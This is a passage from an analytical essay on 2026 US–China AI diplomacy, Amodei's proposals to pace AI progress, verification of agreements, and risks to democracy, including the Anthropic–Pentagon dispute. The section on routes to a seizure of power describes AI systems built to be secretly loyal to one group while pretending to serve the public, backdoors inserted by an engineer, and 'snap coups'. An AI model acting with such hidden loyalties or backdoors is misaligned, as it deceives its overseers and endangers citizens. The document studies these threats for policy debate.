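Yet within days the two governments held their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI in general, and the Chinese text says "AI", so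 the name doesn't mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

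Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just beforehand. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders there that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. They planned to meet again at a summit in the United States before the end of the year.

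Chip controls have therefore not prevented talks, but the talks have not produced any published limit on what either country may build. Anthropic could say that China agreed to talk because it was behind, and its critics could say that China would have offered more without the controls. Trump gave the critics clearer evidence in September, when he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

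### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei's 2024 strategy called for "scaling quickly". By September 2026 he wanted to go more slowly, in three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each AI company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
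3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and anyone can check compliance.

He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study those behaviors. He argued that companies could gain time for this research without giving up the American lead.

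The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, focuses on domestic law. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic began with a 14-day wait and postponed its next large training run by six weeks. In a footnote, Amodei also praises the incident channel with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei backs three bills to restrain China and believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

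He went further a week later, in a post on 6 December, saying that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but both should join a global pause if China did. He called the chances of China agreeing "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also doubted such a pause would last. Jeong (2026), in the Korean article *The US Alone Must Not Stop AI Development*, adds that he wanted the agreement to be verifiable and called for separate negotiations to limit military uses of AI, such as biological weapons.

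Amodei thought a general slowdown was more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies and constrain Chinese companies through export controls and better security, while China would limit its own AI because AI threatens the Communist Party. His expectation about China resembles Tegmark's hope that each country will restrain itself out of self-interest. So Amodei has accepted much of the objection to speed, but he still rejects the objection to seeking a lead, and chip controls remain central to his plan.

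### A deal first?

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think Amodei has the order wrong. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a 1 December reply to his second essay, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback is close to Amodei's plan.

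Lifland estimates that the domestic measures would gain little time. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of fastest progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. The estimates come from the group's own model and are very uncertain, but they would have to be several times too low for the waiting period alone to provide the year or two that Amodei wants.

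Pausing before a deal would be a gamble, because it would use up part of the American lead and China might keep going. The group accepts that gamble because it doubts that anyone can make superintelligence safe within a year or two. Someone more confident would prefer to keep the lead and negotiate without pausing.

AI Impacts, a research group, questions whether a deal is as hopeless as people assume. It asks what stops Amodei and the heads of three other AI companies from agreeing to a mutual pause, and whether any of them has tried to talk to China's leader. A chief executive can't commit a government, but the estimate of "very low" odds comes before any known attempt to negotiate a pause.

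### Could either side check?

In the game above, the outcome depends on how confident each country is that the other is holding back. Verification could provide that confidence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed the letter and Anthropic endorsed it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* compares the tools the signatories want with those that let nuclear powers keep agreements without relying on trust alone.

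Outsiders can spot a large data centre much more easily than they can tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project would solve this through openness. His "Plan A" is a verified deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until around 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a system in which companies would publish their architectures, their training methods and the activities of their training centres, while data centres that serve customers would stay private.

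*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, concedes that it would give up the American lead and that inspections might leak sensitive information. This is the most direct conflict between seeking a lead and seeking restraint, because a country that wants to stay ahead has to guard secrets that inspectors might need to see.

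Chip controls both help and hinder verification. With fewer chips, China could do less harm by cheating. But controls also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are the ones inspectors are least likely to find.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. In November, Bessent described incident alerts and exchanges of testing methods, which would not require either country to let the other inspect a data centre.

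## Would a democracy with AI dominance stay democratic?

Suppose a race for AI ends without a war and people keep control of what they have built. A few of those people will still be in charge of it. Some critics argue that the winning country could then stop being a democracy, for these reasons:

1. Rulers depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak or delay an illegal order, and workers can strike.
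2. Powerful AI could do all of this work without refusing.
3. A race puts that AI in few hands, quickly and often in secret.
4. Those few then have an advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign rivals.
5. So a coalition of democracies could win abroad and lose its democracy at home.

Amodei accepts the first two steps. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, he writes that autocrats today can only be as brutal as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI would remove this limit. He also thinks democracy depends on the economy needing the whole population, and he worries that democracy may stop working if people lose that leverage.

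Supporters of the race to superintelligence assume that it could overpower China's armed forces. Katzke and Futerman argue that if so, the company, project leader or security officials who control it could also overpower the rest of the United States. They agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States stayed a liberal democracy. They doubt that it would, because its citizens would have had no say in a system that a small group built in a hurry and in secret.

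They want a superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier does when refusing illegal orders. Working out those principles takes engineering, but also political philosophy and public oversight, which a race may leave no time for. If nobody can restrain such a system, they write, the best remaining outcome may be "enlightened despotism".

A country's lead over its rivals may matter less to its own democracy than this argument implies. The American military could already defeat any group of American civilians. One reason it doesn't rule the country is that a coup would need the cooperation of thousands of people, many of whom would refuse. The danger to democracy depends on how few people a ruler needs, and automation could lower that number even in a country with no lead. So the objection is partly to any automation of armies and governments.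 Racing adds to the danger by leaving less time for safeguards and giving officials a reason for secrecy.

### Routes to a seizure of power

Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence subverts the existing political and military authorities. The plotter wouldn't need to hold office, since an engineer or a hacker could insert a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of the system.

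They also quote *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, which describes several routes:

- The head of an AI project replaces employees with AI systems that are loyal only to that person.
- Someone builds AI that is secretly loyal to one person or group. Like a spy, it pretends to serve the law and the public. Because a whole AI workforce can descend from a few systems, one act of tampering could corrupt all of it.
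- A small group keeps the best AI for itself and uses it to plan political strategy, write propaganda and find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. This could help with an ordinary coup, or with a slower erosion of democracy.

Davidson and his co-authors consider leaders inside AI projects the likeliest source of secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries.

Competition between AI companies offers some protection. If several companies have similar systems, no group has exclusive access, and one company's AI can help inspect another's. Amodei's plan leaves development to competing companies, so it is safer in this respect than a single national project. But he expects a feedback loop to make a lead over China durable, and the same loop could let one American company get far ahead of the others.

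### A leader, a company or a coalition

A president or prime minister who had won power fairly could use AI to keep it. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he worries about, behind only the Chinese Communist Party. He compares these democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. Because AI tools need so few operators, a government could use them to get around the rules that stop armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own citizens. Amodei notes that some of those rules are already eroding.

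AI companies come fourth on Amodei's list, after undemocratic countries with large data centres. They have the models and the expertise, and some could influence hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls the East India Company, a British trading firm that acquired many of the powers of a state.

A democratic coalition could dominate other countries without a coup at home. Britain gave more of its own people the vote during the nineteenth century while ruling India without Indian consent. Amodei writes that if one country's military alone controlled powerful AI, other countries would be like mice at war with humans. He is describing the path to a global dictatorship, but those countries would be no safer if the dominant country were a democracy.

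Whose consent matters is harder to settle. China's government doesn't answer to voters, so its objections may not be shared by the Chinese people, some of whom might welcome outside pressure on the Communist Party. But the Chinese people couldn't vote the coalition out either, so its members' domestic safeguards would do little to protect them. Cankaya and Krys's proposal to share power over AI addresses this danger more directly.

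### Amodei's safeguards

In January, Amodei proposed that democracies use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He argued that existing law may not be enough, because the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could use them to estimate the loyalties of most citizens.

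Amodei did not want to ban autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them against invaders. His main fear was that operating a drone army would take too few "fingers on the button."

In June he made more specific proposals:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. Judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority.
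- The government should not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country, and ideally the ban would cover the police.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies and analysing it for surveillance.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the government's.
- Countries should have to adopt similar safeguards to join the coalition.

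The membership condition is weakest against the United States, the country most likely to dominate. The coalition could turn away a small country that spied on its citizens, but expelling the United States would end the coalition's lead. Members would also keep full authority over their own affairs, so the others could hardly enforce the condition.

Only American institutions would then be left to restrain the American government. A court order will stop a drone army only if the drones' software complies with court orders, and someone outside the executive branch would have to verify that before an emergency.

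### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government fought over two of these limits. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote surveillance law. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

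On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) that no American company had ever received such a designation.

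The government had made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August, the California court ruled against one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair hearing and violated procurement law. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in military use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before declaring it a threat.

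The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and the other designation was still in force. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an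 essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

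Critics of Amodei's strategy can find a lot of support in this dispute. The government that would lead his coalition punished a company for insisting on limits much like the ones he thinks a democracy needs, and it did so when the US led China by only months. Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, so both questions remain open if a supplier with fewer scruples agrees to those uses.

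The government's supporters can reply that voters elected the president, not Amodei. A company that decides which operations an army may carry out has begun to rival the state, a danger Amodei himself lists. Anthropic accepted in February that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and its lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could have declined to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, but it also means that a company's refusal protects nobody if the Pentagon can buy from a willing competitor.

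People who trust American institutions can point out that Anthropic sued the government, won one of the two cases and kept criticizing it. Supporting briefs came from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. A Chinese company that refused its country's army could hardly expect the same. But the dispute was still unresolved almost nine months after the designation, and Amodei himself fears that someone could seize power too quickly for anyone to respond.

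The appeals ruling also creates a problem for Amodei's safeguards. Katzke and Futerman want AI that refuses illegal orders, and Amodei wants autonomous weapons that obey courts as well as commanders. The court's majority counted built-in refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier. If the ruling stands, companies will have a commercial reason to sell the government AI that never refuses. Congress could change that by requiring such refusals by law, which would also answer the complaint that a private company had chosen them.

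### Should Amodei be setting the pace?

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of tech executives' manifestos, objects to Amodei's role in making the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's September essay on slowing down AI. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei will revise them if they get in its way. As evidence of Amodei's priorities, Karpf notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

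Karpf is particularly sceptical of the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He argues that the comparison with bank supervisors fails because banks admit them only under government orders backed by large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI companies paid them well, the evaluators would depend on the companies they inspect, but if they earned a fifth as much as the employees around them, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

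This is a strong criticism of voluntary oversight, but Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block dangerous ones. A president could use those powers against a company that had refused a request. Amodei anticipates this and asks for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and American courts would again have to enforce those protections.

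### Compared with what?

Defenders of Amodei's strategy can concede much of this and still prefer a dominant democracy to a dominant autocracy, which might close every route to reform. In a democracy, voters can remove a bad government, judges can overrule it and journalists can expose it. Amodei adds that even a balance between several AI powers could leave each free to repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to help them resist.

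This comparison favours democracies as they are now. Dominance could weaken their ability to correct their mistakes, in part by impairing voters' judgement if AI propaganda works as well as Amodei fears. It would also remove help from outside, because no foreign army could defeat a state with a decisive lead in AI. In Germany, foreign armies defeated the dictatorship that had replaced democracy in 1933.

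An "eternal 1991" would also have to survive every future government. If, for illustration, a dominant democracy faced a 1 per cent chance each year of an irreversible takeover, it would more likely than not fall within 70 years.

The comparison is a strong argument against letting China take the lead. But Tegmark, Katzke and Futerman want neither government to have such power, so the comparison persuades them only if they also share Amodei's doubt that mutual restraint would last.
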